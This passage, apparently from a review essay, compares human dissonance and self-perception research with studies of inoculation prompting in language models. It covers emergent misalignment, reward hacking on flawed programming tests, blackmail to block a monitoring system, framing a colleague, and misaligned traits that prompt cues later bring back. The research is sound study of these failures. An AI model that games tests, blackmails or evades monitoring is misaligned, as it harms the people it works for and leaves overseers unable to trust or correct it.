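The first study consisted of 150 separate conversations in which GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Putin, 50 against him, and 50 about the normal distribution in statistics. For the Putin essays, the researchers told the model that it could choose freely which side to take, but that one side would be more useful to them. In the next prompt, they introduced an "unrelated task" and told the model not to base its answers on the previous task. They then asked four questions about Putin, on his leadership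 overall, his effect on Russia, his management of the economy and his vision, each answered on a seven-point scale.

Compared with the statistics essays, praise of Putin raised the ratings (d = 2.16) and criticism lowered them (d = 1.80), both very large effects. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025), GPT-4o rated Putin's overall leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing to write the positive essay than after choosing the negative one.

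These values of d are much larger than the 0.31 for students and the fee rise, but the two are not really comparable, because Cohen's d divides by the spread of the answers. Answers probably varied much less across the 150 conversations, which all used the same model and nearly the same prompts, than among students with different opinions and experiences. The shift of 1.5 points on a seven-point scale gives a better idea of the effect's size, which is substantial but not as extraordinary as the d values suggest.

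A model that predicts text tends to continue in line with the text it already has, so an essay praising Putin makes later praise more likely, whatever the reason for the essay. Lehr and colleagues called this a "context window effect", after the text that a model can take into account when it responds. To test whether it was the whole explanation, they ran a second study of 900 conversations. Half the prompts offered a choice as before, and the other half demanded a particular essay. These are the average ratings of Putin, in standard deviations from the average of all the conversations.

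| Essay | No choice | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| About the normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The ratings after the two Putin essays were 2.32 standard deviations apart with a choice and 1.76 without one. Offering a choice also raised the ratings slightly after the statistics essay. Measured from that essay in the same column, the effect of choice was just under 0.3 in each direction. Without this adjustment, the effect seems uneven, since choice raised the ratings after a positive essay (d = 0.98) much more than it lowered them after a negative one (d = 0.25).

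Better essays might have been more persuasive, so Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the quality and positivity of all 600 essays about Putin. Controlling for these ratings did not noticeably reduce the choice effect.

### Does a choice effect require a self?

Lehr and colleagues argued that an effect caused by the context window should not depend on whether the model had a choice. Theories of the human effect all involve a self that acts freely or under orders, so the researchers suggested that GPT-4o had developed "an analog form of humanlike cognitive selfhood".

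*Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* rejects this interpretation. It argues that seemingly irrelevant details of a prompt can change a model's responses a great deal, and that this can be explained without assuming the model has a self. It also reports a further test in which GPT-4o's ratings followed the slant of an essay regardless of who had written it. Dissonance would not predict this result, because people who read someone else's essay have not contradicted themselves and have nothing to justify.

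That test is good evidence that the essay's content produces much of the shift, but it does not by itself explain why offering a choice made the shift larger. Lehr and colleagues answered a similar criticism in *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025). They said they had claimed only that the model mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient, and they reported new data that they said invalidated their critics' evidence. The version of their paper published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had replaced "cognitive consistency" in the title with "cognitive dissonance", which made the comparison with people more specific.

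The choice effect may come from a pattern in ordinary writing, where someone who volunteers to praise a politician is more likely to admire him than someone whose employer demanded it. A model trained to predict human writing could learn this pattern and use it when predicting what the writer of the essay would say next. The model would then be applying discounting to a character in a text. This explanation would fit the results without treating the effect as an arbitrary quirk of wording or as evidence that GPT-4o has a self or had formed an opinion of its own. Lehr and colleagues did not test it.

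The comparison with people has also become harder. Lehr and colleagues described the large shift in the no-choice conversations as unusual for humans and considered the additional effect of choice humanlike. But the 3,822 students in the fee experiment shifted without a choice, and offering one added nothing. GPT-4o thus behaved more like people as psychology textbooks describe them than like these students. One possible reason is that its training text included many descriptions of the classic experiments, although the ratings can't show where the pattern came from.

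Running 900 conversations with one model is a narrower test than studying 900 people, because repeating a prompt shows only how reliably that model responds to it. The study tested only GPT-4o, with one politician and one way of offering a choice. GPT-4o is also several generations old by 2026, so newer models may respond differently.

For inoculation prompting, the more serious limitation is that GPT-4o learned nothing in these conversations, because its parameters stayed the same. The essay and the request for it were still in the conversation when the model answered the questions about Putin. If asked only about Putin in a new conversation, the model would have had the same probability of giving each answer as before it wrote any essay. The students also gave their opinions right after writing, but whatever had changed in them remained when they left the laboratory.

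The experiment therefore tests whether a model stays consistent within one text. To test what a model learns from an essay, researchers would have to fine-tune copies of it on the same essays, pairing them with an offer of choice for some copies and a command for others. They would then ask each copy about Putin in a new conversation, without the essay or the request.

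## 2025–2026: why the request limits what the model learns

Researchers have two main explanations for inoculation prompting. On the inference account, training teaches the model what kind of character it is playing, and a request makes bad behaviour weaker evidence that the character is bad. On the reduced-pressure account, the request already produces the bad behaviour during training, so training has little left to change. The comparison with people depends partly on which account is right, because the inference account resembles Bem's self-perception theory, while the reduced-pressure account has no obvious counterpart among the human theories.

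### The Assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out the inference account in *The Persona Selection Model*, published on Anthropic's research blog. A language model first learns to predict many kinds of text. To predict what someone in a story or an online forum will say next, it has to represent that person's goals, beliefs and habits. Developers then train it to continue dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". Marks and colleagues treat the Assistant as one more character, and further training as evidence about what that character is like.

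One way to predict what a training example will do is to ask what sort of character would give response y to prompt x. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. Someone who slips security flaws into a customer's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so a model trained on such code may also express a wish to harm people. This is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many others. The same reasoning applies to a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then also stated that the United States has 38 states, as someone in the nineteenth century might.

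When the customer asks for insecure code, even a helpful programmer would write it, so the code is no longer a sign of malice. Marks and colleagues illustrate this with a child who plays a bully in a school play. Praise for the performance teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying would teach the child to bully. They give no data on children.

There is some evidence that characters are involved in emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study of GPT-4o that found a pattern of internal activity that was stronger in misaligned versions of the model. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and strengthening or weakening it changed how misaligned the model was. This suggests that fine-tuning drew on a type of character the model had already learned. The study doesn't show that a request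 works by changing what an act implies about the character, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

Tan and colleagues had already suggested that an inoculation prompt works by "explaining away" the malign intent that a model would otherwise infer from its training data. The term comes from probability theory, where it describes the calculation about lies told for one dollar or for twenty dollars. But Bem's student draws a conclusion about himself, while the model in this account estimates the traits of a character whose words it is predicting.

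### Less for training to change

Tan and colleagues proposed that an inoculation prompt reduces the gap between the model's initial behaviour and the behaviour in the training data. They tracked Qwen2.5-7B as it trained on the arithmetic solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters. At intervals they asked it ten questions with one-word answers, such as the common word for H2O, and measured the probability it assigned to "WATER" and "Agua". When the training prompt asked for Spanish, "WATER" soon became very probable while the probability of "Agua" levelled off, so the model was learning to write in capitals but not in Spanish. Less pressure to learn Spanish would produce this result, although the measurements don't establish the cause.

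In another experiment they created the link between prompt and behaviour themselves. They first trained the model to respond in German to the system prompt "You are Alice." and in Spanish to "You are Bob." They then trained it on more German responses, all with the Alice prompt. Afterwards the model still responded in Spanish to the Bob prompt. When they skipped the first stage, it responded in German to the Bob prompt too.

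The name Alice protected the model only after the model had learned to associate it with German, since the name itself is no reason to speak German. The method was less reliable in a version with capitals and Spanish. The Bob prompt worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, but the Alice prompt was much weaker than an instruction to use capitals.

Wichers and colleagues expressed the reduced-pressure account as a formula:

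change = k(T* − T(M0, Cs))

The change is in how strongly the model shows an unwanted trait under a neutral prompt, from before fine-tuning to after it.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M0 | The model before fine-tuning |
| Cs | The training prompt, including the instruction s |
| T(M0, Cs) | How strongly M0 shows the trait under that prompt |
| T* | The level of the trait that the training data reward |
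| k | How much of the change under the training prompt carries over to the neutral prompt |

The formula assumes that training continues until the model shows the trait at level T* under the training prompt. The trait level under that prompt then changes by T* − T(M0, Cs), and multiplying this change by k gives the change under the neutral prompt.

Suppose the trait runs from 0 to 100, T* is 90, the model starts at 5 under a neutral prompt, and k is 1.

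| Training prompt | Trait it elicits before training | Change | Trait afterwards, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 5 | +85 | 90 |
| Weak instruction | 60 | +30 | 35 |
| Strong instruction | 90 | 0 | 5 |

If k were 0.5, the weak instruction would leave the trait at 20. An instruction that elicited more than 90 should push the trait below its starting level, and Wichers and colleagues saw a case of this in a small experiment.

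However, k can be calculated only after training. If k can differ for every prompt, the formula fits any result, so it makes predictions only if k is similar across prompts. Wichers and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 mini by measuring eight traits after four combinations of training data and instruction. In the 32 comparisons, k was close to 1, and somewhat lower when the changes were large. This supports the formula, but only for mild traits such as brevity and optimism in a single model, and that model also rated the responses.

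The same experiment showed that a prompt can also suppress a useful trait. When the training responses were playful and brief, asking for brief responses prevented the model from becoming brief and left it almost as playful as ordinary training would have. When the responses were empathetic and playful, asking for playful ones prevented the model from learning either trait, because playful responses also tend to be empathetic and the prompt had elicited both. This is the general weakening that Maslach could detect in people by using true statements, except that here the formula predicts which other traits will be weakened.

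### How well elicitation predicts protection

The formula implies that developers can choose an inoculation prompt without training on it, by trying several on the original model and picking the one that elicits the most bad behaviour. Wichers and colleagues checked this by correlating how much bad behaviour each prompt elicited with how well it kept the model from learning that behaviour in training.

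| Unwanted behaviour | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on programming tests | Mixtral | 0.57 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer in mathematics | Gemma 2B | 0.57 |
| Rating restaurants higher when a review mentions ambiance | Llama 3 8B | 0.90 |
| Writing abusive replies to Reddit posts | Qwen 2 7B | 0.69 |

Elicitation accounts for about a third of the variation in protection when the correlation is 0.57, and about four fifths when it is 0.90. The calculations also included neutral and unrelated instructions, which mostly elicited little and protected little. Including them may have made the correlations higher than they would be among serious candidates alone.

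The amount of cheating a prompt elicited before training did not always predict how well it worked as an inoculation. In the cheating experiment with Qwen 2, none of the inoculation prompts elicited cheating before training, yet all of them reduced it afterward. For Mixtral, a prompt containing an example of a cheating solution elicited no cheating but still worked well.

These cases may still be consistent with reduced pressure, because counting cheats is a crude measure of how probable they are. A prompt could make a cheating solution a thousand times more probable without one appearing in a small sample. Training responds to the probability, so it would still have less to change. Comparing −log p(y | x) and −log p(y | x′) for each prompt before training would show whether this happened.

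The opposite failures are harder to explain. Three instructions often made Gemma agree with wrong answers but gave little protection. Other instructions that elicited this agreement at similar rates differed greatly in how well they protected. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". The formula can describe such differences only if k varies between prompts, and it doesn't explain why k should vary.

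Instructions to praise the user also failed to stop the model from agreeing with wrong answers, but they did reduce how often it praised users who were wrong. The formula predicts this because the prompts had elicited praise, not agreement.

### Prompts that excuse nothing

Tan and colleagues found that adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data greatly reduced emergent misalignment. The prompt doesn't ask for insecure code or explain why anyone would want it, so it should have failed if inoculation works by giving the model a good reason for bad behaviour. It resembles the labels in Kraut's charity experiment and Miller's litter experiment, but those labels made people behave more as described.

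Inoculation prompting worked for models trained on insecure code and on reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in a test). It also worked for a dataset of odd tastes, in which the model says, for example, that it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. These responses are harmless, but training on them had somehow made models misaligned. So the prompt did not have to describe the data accurately, but its content still mattered. A similar-looking prompt about users often asking for code gave no protection, and prompts that mentioned "malice" worked better than those that mentioned only being "evil".

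A simple model of training suggests how the label could fit the inference account, which it seems to contradict. Suppose that the Assistant can be either helpful or malicious, and that the prompt affects which one the language model expects. In an ordinary conversation, the language model gives the malicious character a 1 per cent probability. A helpful Assistant writes insecure code 2 per cent of the time without a request and 90 per cent of the time with one. A malicious Assistant writes it 80 per cent of the time without a request and 90 per cent of the time with one. The label raises the probability of the malicious character to 95 per cent before any code appears. These numbers are invented, and the third column is calculated from them using Bayes' rule.

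| Training prompt | Probability of malice before the code | After the code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 29% | 28 points |
| Asks for insecure code | 1% | 1% | 0 points |
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant" | 95% | Over 99% | 5 points |

If one adjustable number sets the weight the model gives by default to a malicious Assistant, and the prompt adds to or subtracts from that number, then each training step changes the number in proportion to the difference in the last column. That difference is small with a request because a helpful Assistant would also comply, and small with the label because the label already makes a malicious Assistant likely in that conversation. Both leave the default nearly unchanged, though only the request provides an excuse for the behavior.

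In this model the two accounts overlap, because the inference about character determines which traits the pressure acts on. The formula also needs something like this inference to explain emergent misalignment. A request for insecure code mainly elicits insecure code, and the training data contain no threats to harm people, so the formula doesn't directly explain why the request prevents the model from making such threats later. It could explain this if the request removed the pressure to make the Assistant malicious.

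Another result from Tan and colleagues is hard to explain as inference about a character. They told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it generate lists of random numbers, then trained a fresh copy on the numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 25 per cent of the time, up from about 10 per cent. Adding a system prompt about loving owls to the training data prevented the increase, and so did one about hating owls. A prompt about loving birds didn't prevent it. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to give more weight to the word "owl", and that any mention of owls in the prompt made this unnecessary. They describe these results as preliminary.

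### Steering and adapters

Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes a model's activations during fine-tuning instead of using an inoculation prompt. Activations are lists of numbers that a model produces as it processes text. Researchers can find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait such as flattery or malice. They push the activations in that direction during fine-tuning and stop afterwards. The model then shows less of the trait than it would after ordinary training on the same data.

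In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead put the unwanted trait into a removable adapter, a small set of extra parameters that can be trained while the rest of the model stays fixed. In one experiment, the training data were dangerous recommendations about extreme sports, translated into French. The researchers wanted the model to learn to respond in French without becoming misaligned.

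The researchers first trained one adapter on 5,000 unrelated chat responses that another model had rewritten to be badly misaligned. With this adapter attached and frozen, they trained a second adapter on the French recommendations, then removed the first. The resulting model used French about as much as a model trained with an inoculation prompt, and was less misaligned.

Riché and colleagues tested three versions of the method in nine experiments with different data and models. On average, the method gave better combinations of wanted and unwanted traits than prompts or steering, but the uncertainty was too large to say how much better. Attaching the first adapter lowered the model's initial error on the training data, which supports the idea that the adapter already supplied some of what training would otherwise have taught.

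Neither method states a reason, so this kind of protection doesn't require a stated reason. Characters may still play a role. Marks and colleagues point out that prompts and training shift a model along the same directions that researchers use for steering, and they regard these directions as representations of character traits. Steering might therefore protect a model as the label does, by supplying a malicious Assistant during training.

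That explanation works poorly for another experiment by Riché and colleagues, in which the unwanted trait was the ability to write in a cipher. The cipher moves the first letter of a word seven places along the alphabet, the second letter eight places, and so on, so the French word "oui" becomes "vcr". The researchers trained models on French text in this cipher, hoping they would learn to respond in French without learning the cipher. The inoculation prompt failed because the original model couldn't use the cipher when told to, so the prompt couldn't elicit the trait. The adapters succeeded because the researchers could first train one to use the cipher.

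Writing in a cipher reveals little about anyone's character, so this is good evidence that reduced pressure can work without any inference about the Assistant. The adapters did well in all three experiments in which prompts could not reliably elicit the unwanted trait, but steering did well in only two.

### An excuse learned in advance

Developers can't always control how others later train their model. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether a model could instead learn beforehand that reward hacking is acceptable. If a request protects a model by changing what an act implies, a general belief that the act is harmless might protect it in the same way.

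Jose and Stastny had Claude models write about 56,000 documents from a fictional world in which developers welcome reward hacking because it exposes flaws in their tests. One is a magazine article dated 2035 on how the AI industry came to welcome exploits. They then trained Llama-3.3-70B on these documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text.

The model's answers then favoured reward hacking much more than the original model's did. They still did so when its prompt included a warning that its recent training had been false, and when another model argued against the belief for four turns. The trained model also gave more favourable ratings to the cheating solutions it would later learn from.

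Later experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own responses and training makes the ones that score well more likely. This is closer to the human experiments than supervised fine-tuning is, because the model itself performs the act. Jose and Stastny used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong test cases, so a correct program would fail. The system prompt described how to cheat by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into the code.

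Some runs on the original model also included an inoculation prompt. One version made passing the grading script the only goal. The other asked the model to cheat whenever it could, to help find flaws in the tests, and added, "Reward hacking is considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case."

Jose and Stastny measured misalignment as the average of ten scores. Eight came from conversations in which another model tested for deception, cooperation with harmful requests and similar behaviour. The other two measured whether the model would use blackmail to block a new monitoring system and whether it would frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

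The original model, trained to cheat without an inoculation prompt, scored between 0.25 and 0.36 in five runs. The model that had first learned from the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008, the lowest value possible with so few runs). The model became more misaligned than if it had never seen the documents, so the belief had not protected it.

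Inoculation prompts kept the original model's scores close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. They also worked on the document-trained model, although the prompt about passing the grading script was unreliable. Jose and Stastny note that Satvik Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts in similar experiments on other models, so the prompts may not work everywhere.

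The documents had also made the model more misaligned before it learned to cheat. Most of this early increase came from the blackmail test, where its score rose from almost 0 to about 0.9, and Jose and Stastny are not sure why. The averages below exclude that test.

| | Before learning to cheat | After learning to cheat | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Document-trained model | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

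The increase was about four times as large for the document-trained model. Most of that increase seems to come from learning to cheat, because training on a version of the problems without the flaws raised the score only to 0.334. The document-trained model learned to cheat sooner, but by the end both models were cheating nearly all the time. The document-trained model's misalignment stopped rising once it was cheating nearly all the time.

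### Why the belief did not protect the model

Jose and Stastny think the model had already learned from ordinary text to associate reward hacking with misconduct, and that the documents were too few to override this. The documents contained about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with hundreds of billions or trillions in a model's original training. They changed what the model said about reward hacking, but may have strengthened the underlying association with misconduct.

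To check whether documents could influence later learning at all, Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 more that linked reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that outcomes determine whether an act is right. After learning to cheat, a model trained on these documents gave consequentialist reasons for its moral choices much more often. Neither the documents nor learning to cheat had much effect alone. They conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one.

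The conclusion is plausible, but the two sets of documents differ in other ways, and the first set was also meant to create a new association between reward hacking and helpfulness. Jose and Stastny acknowledge this. They tested only one original model and one set of programming problems, and larger or more specific collections of documents might work better.

The belief may also have excused a different act from the one the model performed. The fictional magazine article praises systems that find loopholes *and report them*, and a multiple-choice question in the belief tests describes an AI that reports its exploit to its developers. In the programming problems, the model could cheat without reporting anything. Someone can approve of hackers who report security flaws and still distrust those who quietly use them. However, the model gave its own cheating solutions higher ratings, which is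 evidence against this explanation.

The result does not fit the inference account well. Marks and colleagues argue that a model can learn about the Assistant from plain statements as well as from examples. They cite a model that learned from text that an AI called Pangolin responds in German, and then responded in German when told to respond as Pangolin. By the same reasoning, documents that present reward hacking as good conduct should have made reward hacking a weaker sign of malice.

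A defender could reply that the model's answers about reward hacking don't reveal the associations it uses to predict characters. Jose and Stastny propose something close to this. But unless researchers can measure those associations separately, a defender could use this reply to explain away almost any failed prediction. Sivacek made a similar objection to Bem's claim that people infer their attitudes only when their internal cues are weak.

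The reduced-pressure account explains the failure more easily. An inoculation prompt elicits the behaviour during training and is absent later, whereas the documents change M0 itself rather than adding something temporary to Cs, so their effects are present throughout. The account therefore gives no reason to expect the documents to protect the model, although it doesn't explain why they made things worse.

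### One dollar and twenty dollars

Elicitation strength can't explain why, in the 1959 experiment, students paid one dollar to lie rated the work higher than both those paid twenty dollars and those who told no lie. Nearly all the students offered either payment agreed to lie. If agreeing to lie is the human equivalent of showing a trait under a prompt, the formula predicts about the same lasting change in both paid groups. It also predicts little change in either, because training can barely change a response that is already almost certain.

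Applying the formula to people is an inference, and it treats agreeing to lie and liking the work as the same trait. The comparison still shows that the two groups must have differed in something other than compliance.

In both dissonance theory and self-perception theory, how much people's attitudes changed depended on how well the payment seemed to justify the lie. For models, nobody has shown that a better justification gives more protection when two prompts elicit the same amount of bad behaviour. Such prompts can differ greatly in effect even when neither gives a better excuse, as with "Behave as if" and "Respond as if". A direct test would compare a bare order to cheat with one that gives a good reason, with both worded so that the model is equally likely to cheat before training.

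The inference account is closer to the human theories because it gives weight to what an act implies about whoever performs it. But it also resembles the part of those theories that found little support in the largest human test, a 2024 replication. If people inferred what they are like from their acts, as a language model infers what the Assistant is like under the persona model, students told to argue for higher fees should have changed their opinions less than students who could refuse. In the replication, both groups changed by almost the same amount.

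## 2026: what remains when the instruction is removed

An inoculated model that rarely shows the unwanted trait once the instruction is gone may have learned less of the trait, or it may have learned the whole trait and when to show it. The first possibility matches the account of well-paid liars in both dissonance theory and self-perception theory, where the student paid twenty dollars to lie kept roughly the opinion he had before. Neither theory predicts the equivalent of the second possibility, that he would start to like the spools and pegs if he were shown another twenty-dollar bill.

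### How a training prompt becomes a cue

Fine-tuning with an inoculation prompt directly changes only what the model does when the instruction is present. Its behaviour under the ordinary prompt depends on how much of that change carries over. If the same sentence appears in every training example, the model can learn to link the trait to that sentence, with little change to its other behaviour. The trait is then conditional behaviour, which appears only when the prompt contains certain cues, such as that sentence.

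In Wichers and colleagues' formula, k is the share that carries over. The example below applies the formula, with invented numbers, to a trait that starts at 5 under a neutral prompt and reaches 90 in the training data.

| Training prompt | Trait it elicits before training | k | Afterwards, same prompt | Afterwards, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for the trait | 90 | 1 | 90 | 5 |
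| Irrelevant sentence, no cue learned | 5 | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| Irrelevant sentence that becomes a cue | 5 | 0.1 | 90 | 13.5 |

After training, the models in the top and bottom rows both rarely show the trait under a neutral prompt and nearly always show it under their training prompt. But the bottom model learned a great deal from training, while the top one learned nothing because it already obeyed the request. Bringing back the training prompt therefore shows how much a model learned only if researchers also know how the untrained model responds to that prompt.

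In February 2026, Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke argued that inoculation prompts work partly as cues, an idea that *Conditional misalignment* develops further. They repeated or adapted seven setups from the two 2025 papers. They trained some models with the usual fixed instruction and others with an irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about the planet Venus. They trained a third set with thousands of rewordings of the instruction, so that no single sentence appeared throughout the data.

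The irrelevant sentences suppressed at least one trait in five of the seven setups. They can't have excused the traits, so this part of the protection must come from the change of prompt. In the setup with Spanish and capital letters, they suppressed nothing. Similarly, in Tan and colleagues' experiment, a name gave no protection until the model had learned to associate it with a language.

Rewording the instruction usually restored some of the desired trait that the fixed instruction had suppressed. In one case, a model meant to learn French without capital letters recovered its French and still avoided capitals. More often, the unwanted trait also returned. With insecure code, rewording eliminated the reduction in emergent misalignment, but with bad medical advice, a little of the reduction remained.

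Riché and Warncke could not say how much of the apparent protection came from cues, because the share varied so much between setups. They thought that when inoculation works well, most of its effect is genuine. Their experiments are consistent with that view, since rewording may also weaken the inoculation itself by making it harder for the model to connect the instruction with the trait. They also ran each condition only once, so some of the differences between setups may be due to chance.

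### What brings the behaviour back

Tan and colleagues had noticed in 2025 that suppressed traits were fairly easy to bring back. A model trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt gave misaligned answers when a test prompt merely described it as writing secure code. They therefore distinguished inoculation from unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge or a tendency from a model.

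*Conditional misalignment* examined this more systematically. In one experiment, the training data contained insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the questions had a similar classroom framing. Copies trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the framing, so the framing alone did not cause the misalignment. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, with a rate of 0.3 per cent.

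In another experiment, researchers trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The training included a system prompt about taking on unexpected characters in role play. The researchers then asked each copy its name, using the unusual answer format from the 90 questions.

| | How often the model called itself Hitler |
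|---|---|
| Trained without the inoculation prompt | 31% |
| Trained with it, tested without it | At most 1% in seven of ten copies |
| Trained with it, tested with it | Almost 100% |

The prompt doesn't mention Hitler, so the copies weren't simply obeying it in the last row. The bottom two rows suggest that the copies had learned the persona thoroughly and tied it to the prompt. Prompts with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back, as did some that shared only a few words with the original. But results differed widely between copies. One of the ten kept the persona even without a system prompt, so the researchers left that copy out of the later tests. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every copy, and only prompts very similar to that one brought it back.

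Misaligned answers followed a weaker pattern. They made up 11 per cent of answers without inoculation, 6 per cent with it, and 13 per cent when the inoculation prompt was restored.

### A model that lies on request

In the experiment closest to the one from 1959, researchers told GPT-4.1 to lie by giving obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, but to be truthful and helpful about everything else. They kept only confident wrong answers and discarded any that contained a word beginning with "a", so that the model would have something new to learn. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with the same instruction on answers to 6,000 questions, then asked it unrelated questions such as how to make a quick buck.

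When the instruction was present, 11.6 per cent of the answers from the copy trained on its own lies were misaligned. A second copy, trained on wrong answers that another model had written, reached 21.6 per cent. The first copy gave no misaligned answers under a harmless variant of the instruction or under one with the opposite meaning.

These figures reflect more than obedience, because the instruction asked for truthful help with anything other than trivia. A model that was only obeying it would have answered the unrelated questions properly. GPT-4.1 had learned bad behaviour that nobody had requested and linked it to the request for lies. The inference account of inoculation supposes that a request for a lie fully explains the lie. If that were so, the lies should have taught the model nothing bad about the Assistant, with or without the request.

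The difference between the copies fits the reduced-pressure account. GPT-4.1 was already likely to produce its own lies when asked, so training on them had less to change. In further tests with DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, conditional misalignment was greater when the model had been less likely to give the training answers before training. However, training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not help, so this remedy isn't dependable.

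The researchers also tried giving a model reasons for its lies. They had Qwen3-32B write out its reasoning before each wrong answer, for example that the user wanted an incorrect answer, and then trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on the results. With the instruction present, 3.1 per cent of DeepSeek's later answers were misaligned if its training data included the reasoning, and 6.3 per cent if the researchers had removed it. In an earlier version, where Qwen wrote its answers without reasoning, the figure was 18.4 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore appeared even when DeepSeek never saw a reason, and only the drop from 6.3 to 3.1 per cent can be credited to the reasons themselves.

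These results all come from small-scale supervised fine-tuning. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in reinforcement learning, with models that reasoned before answering. But they tested those models without the training prompt, so we can't tell from their figure how much of the misalignment had become conditional on that prompt.

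### Similar inside, different in wording

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) examined models' activations to find out why a prompt with the opposite meaning would revive a trait. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on five sets of harmful advice, with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt in every example. On average, the smaller models gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time without a system prompt and 48.1 per cent of the time with the training prompt.

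For each of a range of test prompts, the researchers recorded the activations just before the model began its answer. They compared these with the average activations from the training examples by calculating

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they have no direction in common. They also measured how similar each test prompt was to the training prompt in meaning, using a separate model that reads only the text. The table gives rank correlations between each measure and how strongly a prompt brought the trait back, where 1 means that the two orders match exactly.

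| Trait | Model size | Similar activations | Similar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers | 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity probably did so badly with capital letters because some test prompts forbade capitals. Those prompts are about the same subject as prompts that demand capitals, but the model evidently treated the two differently.

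The correlations with activations may be somewhat inflated, because Kwon and colleagues chose, from the model's many layers, the one where the correlation was highest. Some of their test prompts were also direct requests for bad behaviour. An untrained model may obey these too, so obedience, rather than anything learned in training, could explain part of both the 48.1 per cent and the correlation. Kwon and colleagues point out that they have not shown that similar activations cause the trait to return.

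If a model learns when to show a trait, developers should be able to teach it a narrower rule. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, did this with clean examples, which showed the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They paired these with varied prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait, and used the inoculation prompt for everything else. The clean examples were 5 per cent of the data but were repeated until they made up a quarter of training. In all six setups, the resulting models showed the unwanted trait less often under prompts other than the inoculation prompt than models given ordinary inoculation did, and on average they kept more of the wanted trait. They still showed more of the unwanted trait than models trained only on clean examples.

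Dymkiewicz and colleagues then replaced up to half of the bad responses under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. The trait became less common under that prompt, roughly in proportion to the number of responses replaced. This suggests that the models learned how often the trait accompanied the instruction, rather than only learning to ignore the instruction.

### When people lose track of the reason

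The nearest human equivalent to removing the instruction is forgetting why one did something. Psychologists have studied a related kind of forgetting, in which someone dismisses a good argument because he distrusts its source, but may be persuaded weeks later, when he remembers the argument and no longer connects it with the source. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) reviews the evidence for this delayed change. Carl Hovland and colleagues first reported it among American soldiers in the Second World War, whose opinions an army propaganda film had influenced more after nine weeks than after five days.

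Hovland and Walter Weiss proposed in 1951 that people stop connecting a message with its source, even if they remember both. Hovland had first thought that people forgot the source, but in later experiments they could often still name it. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021) applies the 1951 idea to warning labels on false news stories, which help only briefly.

The sleeper effect is an uncertain basis for any comparison. Some reviewers in the 1970s advised researchers to stop looking for it, and *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) called it "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate". In that paper's 17 experiments, the effect appeared mostly when the reason for doubt came after the message. Kumkale and Albarracín confirmed this in their pooled data. They also found more delayed persuasion when the arguments and the reason for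 doubt were both initially strong, and when people were able or motivated to think about the message.

The student paid twenty dollars could discount his own words because of the money, so he might gradually come to believe his lie more as he stops connecting it with the payment. No interview took place late enough to show this. It is also unlikely because he knew about the money before he spoke, and the sleeper effect seldom appears when the reason to discount a message comes first. In Freedman's study, children given a mild threat still differed from those given a severe one several weeks later, so the influence of an outside reason doesn't always fade.

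In the sleeper effect, a person is little influenced by an argument while they have a reason to doubt it in mind, and more influenced once that reason has faded. An inoculated model does the opposite, showing the trait when the instruction is present and mostly stopping when it is absent. If the instruction had only held back the effect of the training examples, as distrust holds back the effect of an argument, removing it should have made the trait stronger.

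### Speaking to suit a listener

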